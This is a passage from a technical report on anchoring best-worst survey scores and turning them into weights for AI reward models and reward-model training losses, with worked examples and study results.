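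Lattery suspected that people who see ten items on a screen compare them and call only the best ones "very important", and that they compare less when they see only four. To test this, he gave two further groups, of 142 and 135 people, only 12 of the 20 items each. If people judge each item on its own merits, the share who consider it very important should be the same on the short list as on the full one. The shares were fairly close with the indirect question and further apart with the checklist. Lattery reports this only in charts, without an overall measure, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. But the result fits Orme's finding that the indirect threshold holds even when the list changes a lot.

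A threshold that depends on the list is a problem for anyone who uses it to decide which values to keep. Suppose Ben fills in a checklist of honesty, safety, fairness and privacy, and leaves privacy unticked because it seems the least pressing. He might well tick it on a longer list that also included tradition, power and fame. A designer who drops every value below zero would then keep or discard privacy depending on which other values were listed.

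Lattery also ran the two methods on simulated respondents, and the direct method did better except when a respondent's utilities differed little compared with the random error in the answers. The direct method has an advantage in simulations because it collects an answer about every item, and simulated respondents don't change their standards when the list changes.

### Predicting purchases

Schramm and Lichters checked survey answers against decisions about real products, whereas Orme and Lattery checked them against other survey answers. Schramm and Lichters recruited 448 people interested in PlayStation 5 games and showed them 16 games at fixed prices, in 16 sets of four. In each set, participants picked the game they were most likely to buy and the one they were least likely to buy. The threshold was whether they would buy a game at all. The researchers randomly assigned people to direct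 or indirect anchoring, and to hypothetical questions or questions with possible consequences.

Economists call the use of such consequences incentive alignment. Every participant had a 1-in-40 chance of winning a prize worth €55, made up of a game and cash. In the incentive-aligned groups, any of the best-worst sets could be drawn at random to determine a winner's prize, so people had a reason to answer truthfully. Ordinary best-worst questions can't be incentive-aligned in this way, because someone who wants none of the four games still has to name a best one and could then win it. An anchoring question lets that person decline.

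Everyone then answered the same four test questions, all with possible consequences. Two offered 7 or 11 games and the option to buy nothing. The researchers used the anchored scores to predict the answers. The table shows the results for the first three questions, where random guesses would be right about 11% of the time.

| Group | People | Correct predictions | Average probability given to the actual choice | Predicted a purchase when the person bought nothing |
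|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, hypothetical | 118 | 46.1% | 40.5% | 22% |
| Indirect, hypothetical | 109 | 50.5% | 43.1% | 22% |
| Direct, real consequences | 112 | 63.7% | 52.8% | 10% |
| Indirect, real consequences | 109 | 66.4% | 55.3% | 10% |

Real consequences raised the share of correct predictions by about 17 percentage points and more than halved the overestimate of demand. The opposite error, predicting no purchase when the person did buy, was rare in all four groups (1% to 5%). Some of the improvement may have come from the survey resembling the test, since the incentive-aligned groups had already made 16 rounds of choices for the same prize. Still, the result suggests that people set their threshold too low when a question is hypothetical, as it is in a survey that asks whether a value is "important to me".

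The choice of anchor made no significant difference to the predictions, but the two methods may not be equally good. Indirect anchoring did slightly better in both comparisons, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for direct anchoring to a 9-point advantage for indirect anchoring.

### The same games, a different zero

The two anchors predicted choices about equally well but put the threshold in very different places. Schramm and Lichters ranked 17 alternatives, the 16 games and buying nothing, by average choice probability. With indirect anchoring, buying nothing came first when the consequences were real and second when they were hypothetical. With direct anchoring, it came fifth when they were real and 13th when they were hypothetical. An analyst with only the indirect results could conclude that the games were unattractive, while one with only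 the hypothetical direct results would expect most of them to sell.

Here the indirect method was stricter, the reverse of what Lattery found. This result also contradicts Sawtooth Software's manual, which says the direct method tends to leave more items below the threshold. Schramm and Lichters suggest that the high threshold came partly from the large share of "some" answers, 66% with real consequences and 72% without, and partly from contradictory or missing information about certain games. But "some" also made up 72% of the answers in Lattery's main group, so the share of "some" answers can't be the whole explanation.

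The format of the direct question may also matter. Schramm, Lang and Lichters (2026), in *BiTURF*, point out that Lattery's respondents ticked items on a list, whereas the game study required a yes or no for each game. On a checklist, an empty box counts as "no" even if the person never considered the item. This could make a checklist look strict, though neither experiment tested it. Requiring an explicit answer for every value at least avoids confusing "not important" with "not considered".

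To see what the difference would mean for a shop with room for three games, Schramm and Lichters also looked for the trio that would give the largest share of people at least one game above their threshold. The four versions of the survey produced four different trios, with only *Gran Turismo* in all of them, and the predicted share ranged from 81% to 96%. A designer who picks a few values for an assistant to follow could likewise get a different list after changing only the anchoring question.

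Even with a single method, many items may be too close to the threshold to classify. Schramm and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 112 people who had direct anchoring and real consequences, calculating a range of plausible values for each score. The range for the population average lay entirely below the purchase threshold of zero for eight of the 16 games and included zero for the other eight. One game had an average of 0.05, with a range from -0.80 to 0.90. A designer should look at the range before discarding a value with a slightly negative average.

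### Giving values real consequences

Researchers can't award honesty as a prize the way they can award a video game, but donations are one substitute. Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021), in *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling*, asked 496 people which of nine organisations they were most and least likely to donate to. The list included a children's charity (SOS Kinderdorf), the WWF, PETA, Extinction Rebellion, the German army and two German political parties. The researchers randomly selected one in ten respondents and donated €10 on behalf of each, divided among the organisations that the person preferred. Organisations below the person's threshold got nothing.

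Respondents saw 12 sets of three organisations, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four anchoring questions:

- whether they were likely to donate to all, some or none of the three (the usual indirect question);
- how many of the three they were likely to donate to;
- whether they were likely to donate to the middle one, which they had picked as neither most nor least likely;
- whether they were likely to donate to each organisation, asked once at the end (the direct question).

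In all four versions, SOS Kinderdorf and the WWF were above the threshold on average and the other seven organisations were below it. The amounts donated to each organisation did not differ significantly between versions. For every 100 people, SOS Kinderdorf would receive €329 with the usual indirect question and €343 with the direct one. The average thresholds in these two versions differed by 0.14 utility points, compared with about 1.3 in Lattery's study. The indirect question may have been slightly stricter. Of a possible €1,000, €907 would be donated with the indirect question and €970 with the direct one, which suggests that about 9% of people rejected every organisation in the indirect version and 3% in the direct one.

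Both versions also took about the same time, with medians of 238 and 223 seconds for the whole exercise. The list was short, and people may have found it easy to tell a cause they support from one they don't. The choice of anchor seems to matter little in those conditions.

Beisecker and colleagues recommend asking only about the middle item, because people contradicted themselves least often in that version. But that version also gave people the fewest chances to contradict themselves, since they judged only one item per set. In simulations, the middle-item question recovered the threshold less accurately than the other two indirect versions, and asking for the number of acceptable items was the most accurate. The middle-item question also needs sets of three, because a set of four has two middle items and researchers would have to ask about both.

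The donation study had no hypothetical group, so it can't show whether the money made people's answers more accurate. In a second, purely hypothetical study, 306 people judged nine ways to protect the environment, such as eating less meat and using renewable energy. The average person indicated that they were likely to do all nine. That may be accurate, but the overestimated demand for video games is a reason to doubt it.

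Donations may also motivate people less than prizes. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a field experiment with 808 people in Japan. Financial incentives raised daily steps by about 1,000, while charitable incentives had no effect. In a separate survey, local officials and company employees greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives. Walking takes far more effort than answering a survey, so the finding may not carry over. Still, a researcher who relies on donations should include a group that answers hypothetically, to check that the donations make a difference.

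Even when people care about a donation, it measures their opinion of the organisation as well as of the value. Ana may value privacy but distrust the group that campaigns for it, or value safety but think it already gets enough money. She may also want an AI system to be honest without wanting to donate to anything.

For a reward model, a more relevant incentive would be to let participants' choices determine how an AI assistant behaves while it helps them with a real task, and to tell them so beforehand. Ana would then have a reason to admit that she finds enjoyable replies more important than she likes to say. Researchers would need several working versions of the assistant that differ in how far they promote each value, just as Schramm and Lichters needed every game to be available as a prize. The incentive would also apply only to Ana's own interests. If the question is how the assistant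 should treat other people, she has nothing to lose by giving an answer that sounds good.

### Choosing an anchor

Schramm and colleagues say direct anchoring seems to be more common in practice, and Sawtooth Software uses it in its automated version. Sawtooth has a stake in anchoring because its programs offer both methods. Orme works there, and Schramm receives an academic grant from the company. None of the three has an obvious reason to favour one anchor over the other. The experiments don't show that either anchor is better in general.

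The zero point can move with the method, so scores from different surveys are comparable only if the surveys used the same kind of anchoring question with the same wording. When the decision to keep or drop a value matters a great deal, a survey can include both anchoring questions, as Lattery's did. Values that pass both are fairly safe to keep, and the designer can treat values that pass only one as undecided.

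| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets contain six or more values | Direct | Most indirect answers would be "some", which leaves the middle values undecided |
| Every value needs its own pass or fail | Direct, with a required yes or no | Indirect answers can leave a value without any information |
| The questionnaire has to be short | Direct | Lattery's checklist took 19 seconds, against more than a minute for 15 indirect questions |
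| Different people see different parts of the list, or the list may change later | Indirect, with at most four values per set | The threshold moved less in Lattery's test, and Orme could put a divided list back together |
| The list is too long for one screen | Indirect, or direct with about seven values chosen from each person's ranking | The other values on a screen can affect direct answers |
| The list is short and people have clear opinions about it | Either | Beisecker and colleagues found nearly the same threshold and similar donations |
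| The scores only have to predict which option people choose | Either | Schramm and Lichters found no significant difference in accuracy |
| The designer will drop every value below zero | Both | The two thresholds can differ widely, and neither method is always the stricter one |

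## Turning anchored scores into weights in a reward

An anchored score places a value above or below a threshold, whereas a reward has to rank actions. The usual bridge between them is a weighted sum. For each value *i*, the designer measures how far an action *a* fulfils it, multiplies that measure by the value's weight and adds up the results:

*R*(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight and *f*ᵢ(*a*) is the fulfilment. A best-worst survey can supply only the weights, so the fulfilment measures have to come from elsewhere, such as a panel of raters or a trained classifier. The formula assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a shortfall in another.

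### Why the zero point now matters

Suppose Ana's assistant can take one of two actions. Action X scores 1 on honesty and 0 on everything else. Action Y scores 0 on honesty and 1 on safety, autonomy and enjoyment. With Ana's anchored scores as weights, the reward is 3 for X and 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 for Y, so Y ranks higher.

If we add a constant *c* to every weight, X gains *c* because it fulfils one value, and Y gains 3*c* because it fulfils three. Y's lead becomes 0.5 + 2*c*, so X has the higher reward whenever *c* is below -0.25. A quarter of a point is well within the uncertainty of an anchor. Lattery's two anchoring questions gave thresholds about 1.3 points apart for the same people, and raising Ana's zero point by that much gives X a reward of 1.7 and Y -0.4.

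Adding the constant *c* to every weight can change the order of two actions only if they differ in total fulfilment. If X fulfilled honesty and Y fulfilled safety to the same degree, both would gain the same amount and their order would stay the same. Designers can therefore compare the actions' total fulfilment to see how much a decision depends on the zero point. Adding a constant to the whole reward of every action, instead of to the weights, never changes their order.

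### Five candidate sets of weights

The five methods below for turning Ana's scores into weights all keep her values in the same order, but they lead to different conclusions about which action is better.

| Weights | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored scores, unchanged | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Scores centred on Ana's mean | 1.375 | 0.375 | -0.625 | -1.125 | 1.375 | -1.375 |
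| Exponential shares | 0.631 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.631 | 0.369 |
| exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + 3), divided by the total | 0.361 | 0.295 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| Chance of passing the threshold | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.953 | 2.234 |

Using the anchored scores unchanged requires two assumptions. The first is that a value should stop affecting the assistant when it falls to the threshold, which is false for a demanding threshold such as "very important". The second is that each point of utility should add the same amount of reward. Since utilities measure how reliably Ana prefers one value to another, this assumes that reliability increases in proportion to importance.

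Centred scores are useful for comparing priorities but seem unsuitable as weights, because every value below Ana's own average would get a negative weight.

The exponential shares are Ana's chances of picking each value as best. Ben's shares are identical, so the anchoring question doesn't affect them. A designer who uses them as weights has to assume that the odds of picking one value over another equal the ratio of their importance, which best-worst answers can't establish. The shares make more sense for dividing a fixed total among the values, such as a set number of test questions.

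The formula with a 3 in it, exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + 3), gives the chance that Ana would pick honesty as best if she saw it beside three values lying exactly at the threshold, because each of the three would contribute exp(0) = 1 to the bottom of the logit formula. This transformation does use the anchor. It also compresses high scores, so it suits a designer who thinks that the step from 2 to 3 should add less weight than the step from 0 to 1. But the 3 depends on the size of the choice sets. With sets of five it would be a 4, and Ana's normalised weight for honesty would rise from 0.361 to 0.383 even though she cared about it just as much as before.

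The chance of passing the threshold is exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*)). Schramm and colleagues use this probability to choose product ranges and contrast it with coding each score as pass or fail. In their example, a consumer has a utility of 2.35 for one iced tea and 0.10 for another. Pass-or-fail coding treats the two alike, while the formula gives purchase chances of 0.91 and 0.52. As weights, these probabilities suit a designer who believes a value should count either fully or not at all but is unsure which. They are less suitable if some values should count several times as much as others, because no weight can exceed 1.

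We can't choose among the five by arithmetic alone. A more direct test is to describe X and Y to Ana and ask which she would want. If she consistently prefers X, the unchanged scores are the wrong weights for her, even if the survey measured them carefully.

### What normalising discards

Designers often divide weights by their total so that they add up to one. This divides the rewards for X and Y by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. But it discards information about how much the values matter overall, which was the reason for asking the anchoring question.

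The loss has consequences as soon as the reward includes anything besides the values. Suppose it also includes a score for completing the task, and one reply is a full unit more honest than another but half a point worse at the task. Before normalising, the formula with a 3 in it gives honesty these weights:

| | Honesty weight before normalising | Total of all four weights | Honesty weight after normalising |
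|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.87 | 2.41 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Before normalising, the extra honesty is worth half a point of task performance to Ana but not to Ben, and normalising reverses this. Ben's weight for honesty rises because he cares even less about the other three values.

To avoid this, the designer can keep the original weights and set an exchange rate between the values and the task score. The designer could, for example, estimate the rate by including "completing the task well" as an item in the survey.

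### Scores below the threshold

Ben's anchored scores are -0.5, -1.5, -2.5 and -3. With these as weights, X earns -0.5 and Y earns -7, so an action that fulfils none of the values beats both by earning 0. The result is worse if the fulfilment measure can also go below zero, because a lie that scores -1 on honesty would earn Ben's assistant half a point. Ben indicated only that honesty fell short of "important to me", not that he wanted lies.

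Replacing negative scores with zero removes the error. In Ben's case it also removes every weight, so the reward can't distinguish between actions without something else, such as the task score. A developer who finds a zero weight on honesty unacceptable can set a minimum weight, but should present it as their own decision, since Ben's answers don't support it.

A negative weight is appropriate when people have said that they want less of something. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project on what people want from chatbots, asked participants to rate criteria for a reply from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the reply hints that poorer people are lazy. Its average rating was negative, so subtracting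 points for such a reply follows what the participants asked for.

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) rules out negative weights. In its model, a person can be indifferent to a value but can't want an action to work against it. That assumption is reasonable for honesty and safety, but it fits less well with a list like Schwartz's, since some people object to power or tradition.

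### Units and ranges

A weight is an amount of reward per unit of fulfilment, so its meaning changes with the unit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability and considers efficiency twice as important. They measure efficiency as negative travel time and sustainability as negative fuel use, because less of each is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Reward (2 × efficiency + sustainability) | Reward with time in units half as long |
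|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 | -9.2 |
| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 | -9.6 |

The highway wins in the original units, but the city centre wins when time is measured in units half as long, which doubles the efficiency figures (last column). The driver's opinion and the roads are the same in both cases, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the units.

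Even if every measure runs from 0 to 1, the designer still has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for. Suppose the honesty scale runs from constant lying to complete candour, and the right weight for it is 3. If the assistant's drafts all score between 0.8 and 1, the designer might rescale the scores so that 0.8 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. One unit would then represent a fifth as much honesty as before, so the weight should fall to 0.6. Keeping it at 3 would give honesty five times too much weight.

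Decision analysts have studied this problem for decades, because they use the same weighted sum to compare cars, jobs or building sites. Monat (2009) distinguishes two kinds of weight in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. An importance weight reflects how important a person considers a category, such as price, while a swing weight reflects how important they consider the change from the worst to the best level of that category. To obtain swing weights, an analyst typically asks people to imagine an option that is at its worst in every category and say which category they would improve first. That improvement gets 100 points, and people rate the others in proportion.

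Best-worst scores for the names of values are much closer to importance weights, since a question about "honesty" doesn't mention any levels. Monat gives an example of what can go wrong with such weights. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. A Cavalier costs $15,900, a Saturn $16,000 and an Accord $16,100. On each attribute, the analyst gives the worst of the three cars 0 and the best 10. The Cavalier is worst or tied for worst on everything except price, but it wins because it is $100 cheaper than the next car.

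| Weights | Weight for price | Cavalier | Saturn | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights, not adjusted for range | 0.700 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Partly adjusted | 0.507 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Fully adjusted | 0.179 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

These totals follow from Monat's table of weights and scores, although his text gives the Accord's unadjusted total as 0.3, apparently a misprint. The partly adjusted weights assume that the buyer allows for the narrow price range about as well as people did with swing weights in one experiment. With these weights, the Cavalier still narrowly wins.

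Experiments have repeatedly found that people adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both methods they tested. They also devised an index that equals 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Their results average 0.34, according to Monat's review. A 1995 study by Gregory Fischer found 0.12 for direct judgements of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for methods in which people trade one attribute off against another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to the range than did direct ratios or weights from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people state how much more important one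 criterion is than another. Rezaei's best worst method also relies on stated ratios of importance, so it may have the same weakness.

One explanation is that people imagine their own range. Someone who hears "honesty" may think of everything from fraud to full disclosure, and see no reason to change their answer when two drafts are almost equally honest. That would be sensible, but the researcher doesn't know what range the person had in mind.

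Researchers disagree about the remedy. Monat reports that Martin Weber and Katrin Borcherding reviewed much of the same evidence and advised against methods based on judgements of importance. Monat thinks people's sense of importance is stable and that analysts should change the scales instead. In his example, three televisions cost between $5,050 and $5,200, and the buyer considers $4,000 the ideal price and $6,000 the highest tolerable one. On a scale with those endpoints, the cheapest television scores 4.75 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 4, instead of the 10 and 0 they would get if the scale covered only the prices of the three televisions.

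Monat's approach has a practical advantage for a reward because the same weights have to work across thousands of situations, and nobody can ask people for new weights each time the range changes. But the survey would have to show respondents the endpoints, so that Ana knows which best and worst kinds of honesty she is judging.

### Best-worst questions about levels

Another option is the profile case, in which people pick the best and worst features of a single assistant. A choice model then puts the levels of all the values on the same utility scale. Suppose it gives these results for Ana:

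| Value | Lower level | Utility | Higher level | Utility | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Admits only serious mistakes | 1.0 | Admits every mistake | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Autonomy | Acts without asking | -2.0 | Asks permission first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Enjoyment | Dull replies | -1.0 | Lively replies | -0.5 | 0.5 |

Both honesty levels have higher utilities than any other level, but autonomy has the largest swing. The swings can serve directly as weights if each fulfilment measure runs from 0 at the lower level to 1 at the higher one.

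These weights also have a true zero, even without an anchoring question. Adding a constant to all six utilities leaves every swing unchanged, and a swing of zero means that Ana is indifferent between the two levels. An anchor is still needed to learn whether she finds a level acceptable.

The arithmetic supports this remedy, but none of the range experiments above used best-worst questions. Fischer found the most adjustment when people had to give up one improvement to get another, which profile questions don't require. The method also needs a longer questionnaire, and noisy answers still shrink the swings.

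### Combining people

An assistant with many users needs either one set of weights for everyone or a set for each group. If the designer averages anchored scores to get these weights, the result depends on whether they remove negative scores before or after averaging.

| Method | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Ana and Ben, then set negatives to zero | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
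| Set negatives to zero, then average Ana and Ben | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

With the first method, Ben's low scores cancel Ana's concern for autonomy and enjoyment, and X wins. With the second, Ben counts as indifferent and Y wins. The second method is easier to defend if a score below the threshold means only that a value doesn't matter to someone. Neither works if Ben uses the word "important" more strictly than Ana, because both averages would treat a difference in word use as a difference in values.

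If users fall into groups with opposite priorities, an assistant trained on their average weights would make compromises that neither group wants. Using separate weights for each group avoids this, as long as the system can tell which group a user belongs to.

Every score is an estimate, and a designer who passes on only the averages hides how uncertain the scores are. Hierarchical Bayes produces thousands of plausible sets of scores, called posterior draws, and the designer can repeat the whole decision with each one. Schramm and colleagues did this with 3,000 draws from the video game survey to find the three games that would attract the most buyers. The best trio came first in 53% of the draws and the runner-up in only 9%, even though their estimated reach was close, at 86.4% and 85.6%.

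In Ana's case, Y leads X by 0.5. If each of her four scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lead has a standard deviation of 1.0, and Y wins in about 69% of draws. An error in the threshold is more damaging because it moves all four scores together and changes the lead by twice its size. Adding a threshold error with the same standard deviation reduces Y's wins to about 64% of draws. The designer has to keep the scores from each draw together, because shuffling them between draws would hide the errors they share.

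If the weights are the scores themselves and the aim is to maximise the expected reward, this uncertainty doesn't change which action is best, because the average reward over all draws equals the reward from the average weights. It matters when the designer transforms the scores or drops values below zero, because the average of the transformed scores differs from the transformed average. The designer should therefore transform the scores in each draw before averaging.

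### Learning weights from choices between actions

Value-system learning estimates people's weights from the actions they choose, without asking them to compare the names of values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide it into two tasks. The first is to learn a fulfilment measure for each value from experts' judgements of which action serves that value better. The second is to learn each person's weights from their choices. The first task provides the fulfilment measures that the weighted sum needs and a best-worst survey doesn't collect. The method assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means in the setting, and that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum.

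Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups. The data are comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. For each pair, a person indicates which trajectory is better overall and which is better on each separate value. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate from a fixed set of comparisons and then repeats these steps:

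1. It tries out actions using the current weights.
2. It asks some people to compare trajectories from those trials.
3. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match that person's answers.
4. It updates the fulfilment measures and each group's weights, then improves the behaviour for each group.

The weights come from the exponential shares formula, so they are positive and add up to one. The formula causes no problem here because the algorithm adjusts its inputs until the weighted sum predicts choices between whole trajectories, rather than using best-worst utilities as the inputs. Those choices depend on how much of each value is at stake. The weights still don't show how much a person cares about the values overall.

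The researchers tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, 15 firefighters had five ways of weighing professionalism against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 agents driving a car had 14 ways of weighing achievement, safety and comfort. The table shows how often a group's weights matched its members' answers on comparisons held back for testing.

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
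|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Earlier method that learns from preferences but doesn't form groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Grouping from a fixed set of comparisons, with no new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method usually found four groups of firefighters, close to the true five, and four to six groups in the car problem, where asking new questions made the largest difference. In the firefighter problem, only 47% of the groups' weights led to exactly optimal behaviour, though the rest came close. Some groups with different weights also behaved identically.

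The simulated agents followed weighted sums, so these results show that the algorithm can recover such weights where they exist, but not that people's values take this form. A person would also have to judge many pairs of trajectories, and the researchers want to reduce the number of questions before using the method in practice.

### CoVal's weighted criteria

In CoVal, people state their weights directly, but for concrete criteria instead of general values. Hitzig and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where values conflict. For each request, participants ranked four replies and rated six criteria, and they could also add and rate their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

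The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. Each criterion that a reply satisfies contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so one that its author rated 9 contributes 9 × 1 = 9, three-quarters as much on the strength of one person's opinion. The formula also hides divisions, since a criterion that half the raters gave 8 and the other half gave -8 contributes nothing.

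The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, weights them equally, and calculates the share that a reply satisfies.

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, rank three replies to each of a sample of 140 requests. The reply with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%. Larger differences in score predicted people's preferences more reliably.

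The core version did as well as the full one, even though it doesn't weight the criteria it keeps by how strongly people feel about them. For these replies, choosing the right criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely. This is only weak evidence against detailed weights in general, because the ratings had already helped to select the core criteria, and one of the three replies had been rewritten to satisfy criteria from the full version.

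CoVal avoids some of the problems with scores for general values. Zero means a person doesn't care either way, and because a reply either satisfies a criterion or doesn't, the rating refers to a fairly definite change. But people can still rate everything as important, and each criterion applies only to the request it was written for. Hitzig and colleagues regard CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. They warn that a system trained to maximise the score might write long, checklist-like replies that satisfy the criteria only superficially.

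| | Anchored best-worst survey | Value-system learning | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Names of values | Pairs of trajectories | Criteria for a reply to one request |
| Meaning of a zero weight | The value is at the chosen threshold | The value doesn't affect choices | The person doesn't care either way |
| Source of the fulfilment measure | Separate from the survey | Learned from comparisons on each value | A check of whether the reply meets each criterion |
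| Main test so far | Predicting purchases and recovering divided lists | Recovering the weights of simulated agents | Predicting people's rankings of new replies |

None of these studies uses anchored best-worst weights for values in a reward. Because the two tasks in value-system learning are separable, researchers could learn the fulfilment measures from comparisons on each value and take the weights from an anchored survey. They could also ask the survey respondents to choose between whole replies, then test which transformation of the scores best predicts those choices and whether any predicts them better than equal weights.

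## Training a reward model on best-worst judgements of outputs

Instead of using survey weights and fulfilment measures, a designer can ask people to judge an assistant's replies directly. Ana reads a request and four replies to it, then picks the best and the worst. A neural network learns from thousands of such picks to give each reply a reward that agrees with them. The reward combines honesty, safety and everything else that influenced her into one number, so the designer doesn't have to add the values together but can't read their separate weights from it. The picks still don't fix a zero point, and the distances between rewards depend on how the designer collected the data.

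### Three losses for one answer

Training adjusts the network to minimize a number called the loss, which is lower when the network's rewards make the observed answers more probable. Suppose Ana sees replies A, B, C and D, and picks A as best and D as worst. Let *r* be a reply's reward and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(-*t*)), the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring an option whose score is *t* higher than the other's.

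The full likelihood treats her answer as one choice among the 12 possible best-worst pairs, as in the pair model for value items:

L(full) = -(*r*_A − *r*_D) + log Σ exp(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different replies. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the same kind of formula for many forms of feedback. Somebody who switches off a robot, for example, has also made a choice, since they could have let it continue. In their model, the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Since β is a scale factor, the unit of the reward is as uncertain as the unit of Ana's utilities.

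A developer with software for paired comparisons may prefer to break the answer into the five pairs that it settles:

L(pairs) = -[log σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) + log σ(*r*_A − *r*_C) + log σ(*r*_A − *r*_D) + log σ(*r*_B − *r*_D) + log σ(*r*_C − *r*_D)]

The simplest option keeps only the best and the worst reply:

L(best-worst) = -log σ(*r*_A − *r*_D)

To compare the three, suppose the true rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 and Ana's picks follow the pair model over many repetitions. The "push" in the table is how fast the loss falls as the best reply's reward rises, when all four rewards start equal.

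| Loss | Value when all rewards are equal | Push on the best reply | Learned gap between A and D (true gap 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 2.48 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| All implied pairs | 3.47 | 1.5 | about 2.8 |
| Best against worst only | 0.69 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The five pairs are not independent, because they all come from Ana's two picks. If she clicks on the wrong reply as best, she creates up to three wrong pairs. Treating the pairs as independent overstates the amount of evidence, and in this example it makes the gaps between neighbouring replies 10% to 16% too large. Training on some pairs from an answer and testing on others can also inflate test results, so a developer should keep all the pairs from one answer in the same set.

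Using only the best and worst replies doubles every gap. Under the pair model, the odds of "A best, D worst" against the reverse are exp(2 × 2.5), which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a gap of 5 instead of 2.5. The order of the replies stays correct, but the reward has twice the weight relative to everything else in the training objective. This loss also ignores the two middle replies. The full likelihood avoids both problems with a few more lines of code and no more answers from Ana.

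### What a reward model learns from a perfect judge

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what the Bradley-Terry loss extracts from such data. In their setting, every response has a fixed true reward, no two responses tie, and the judge never makes a mistake. Developers commonly build the data in three steps:

1. A language model generates *N* responses to a prompt.
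2. The judge picks the best one, which becomes the chosen response.
3. The developer pairs it with a rejected response, either the worst of the *N* or a random one of the others.

With *N* = 2, this is an ordinary paired comparison.

To get an exact formula, Pukdee and colleagues first change the third step and take the worst response from a separate batch of *N*. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent. In this version, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, and with unlimited data the learned reward of a response *y* is

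*r*(*y*) = log [P(*y* is the best of *N*) / P(*y* is the worst of *N*)] + *c*,

where *c* can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. A response gets a high reward if it often wins a batch and rarely comes last in one. The formula puts all responses in their true order.

Both probabilities depend on where *y* stands in the pool, meaning everything the language model might generate for the prompt. Let *F* be the share of the pool that is no better than *y*, counting *y* itself, and let *p* be the chance of generating *y*. For *y* to be the best of a batch, all *N* responses must be no better than *y*, but they can't all be worse. The same reasoning applies to the worst:

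P(best) = *F*ᴺ − (*F* − *p*)ᴺ

P(worst) = (1 − *F* + *p*)ᴺ − (1 − *F*)ᴺ

If each response is a small part of the pool, *p* is tiny, and the two expressions are close to *Np* × *F*ᴺ⁻¹ and *Np* × (1 − *F*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing one by the other cancels *Np*, which leaves

*r*(*y*) ≈ (*N* − 1) × log [*F* / (1 − *F*)] + *c*.

The learned reward is therefore (*N* − 1) times the log-odds of the response's position in the pool. Here are some values with *c* = 0:

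| Position in the pool | *N* = 2 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 1.1 | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| 90th percentile | 2.2 | 6.6 | 33.0 |
| 99th percentile | 4.6 | 13.8 | 68.9 |

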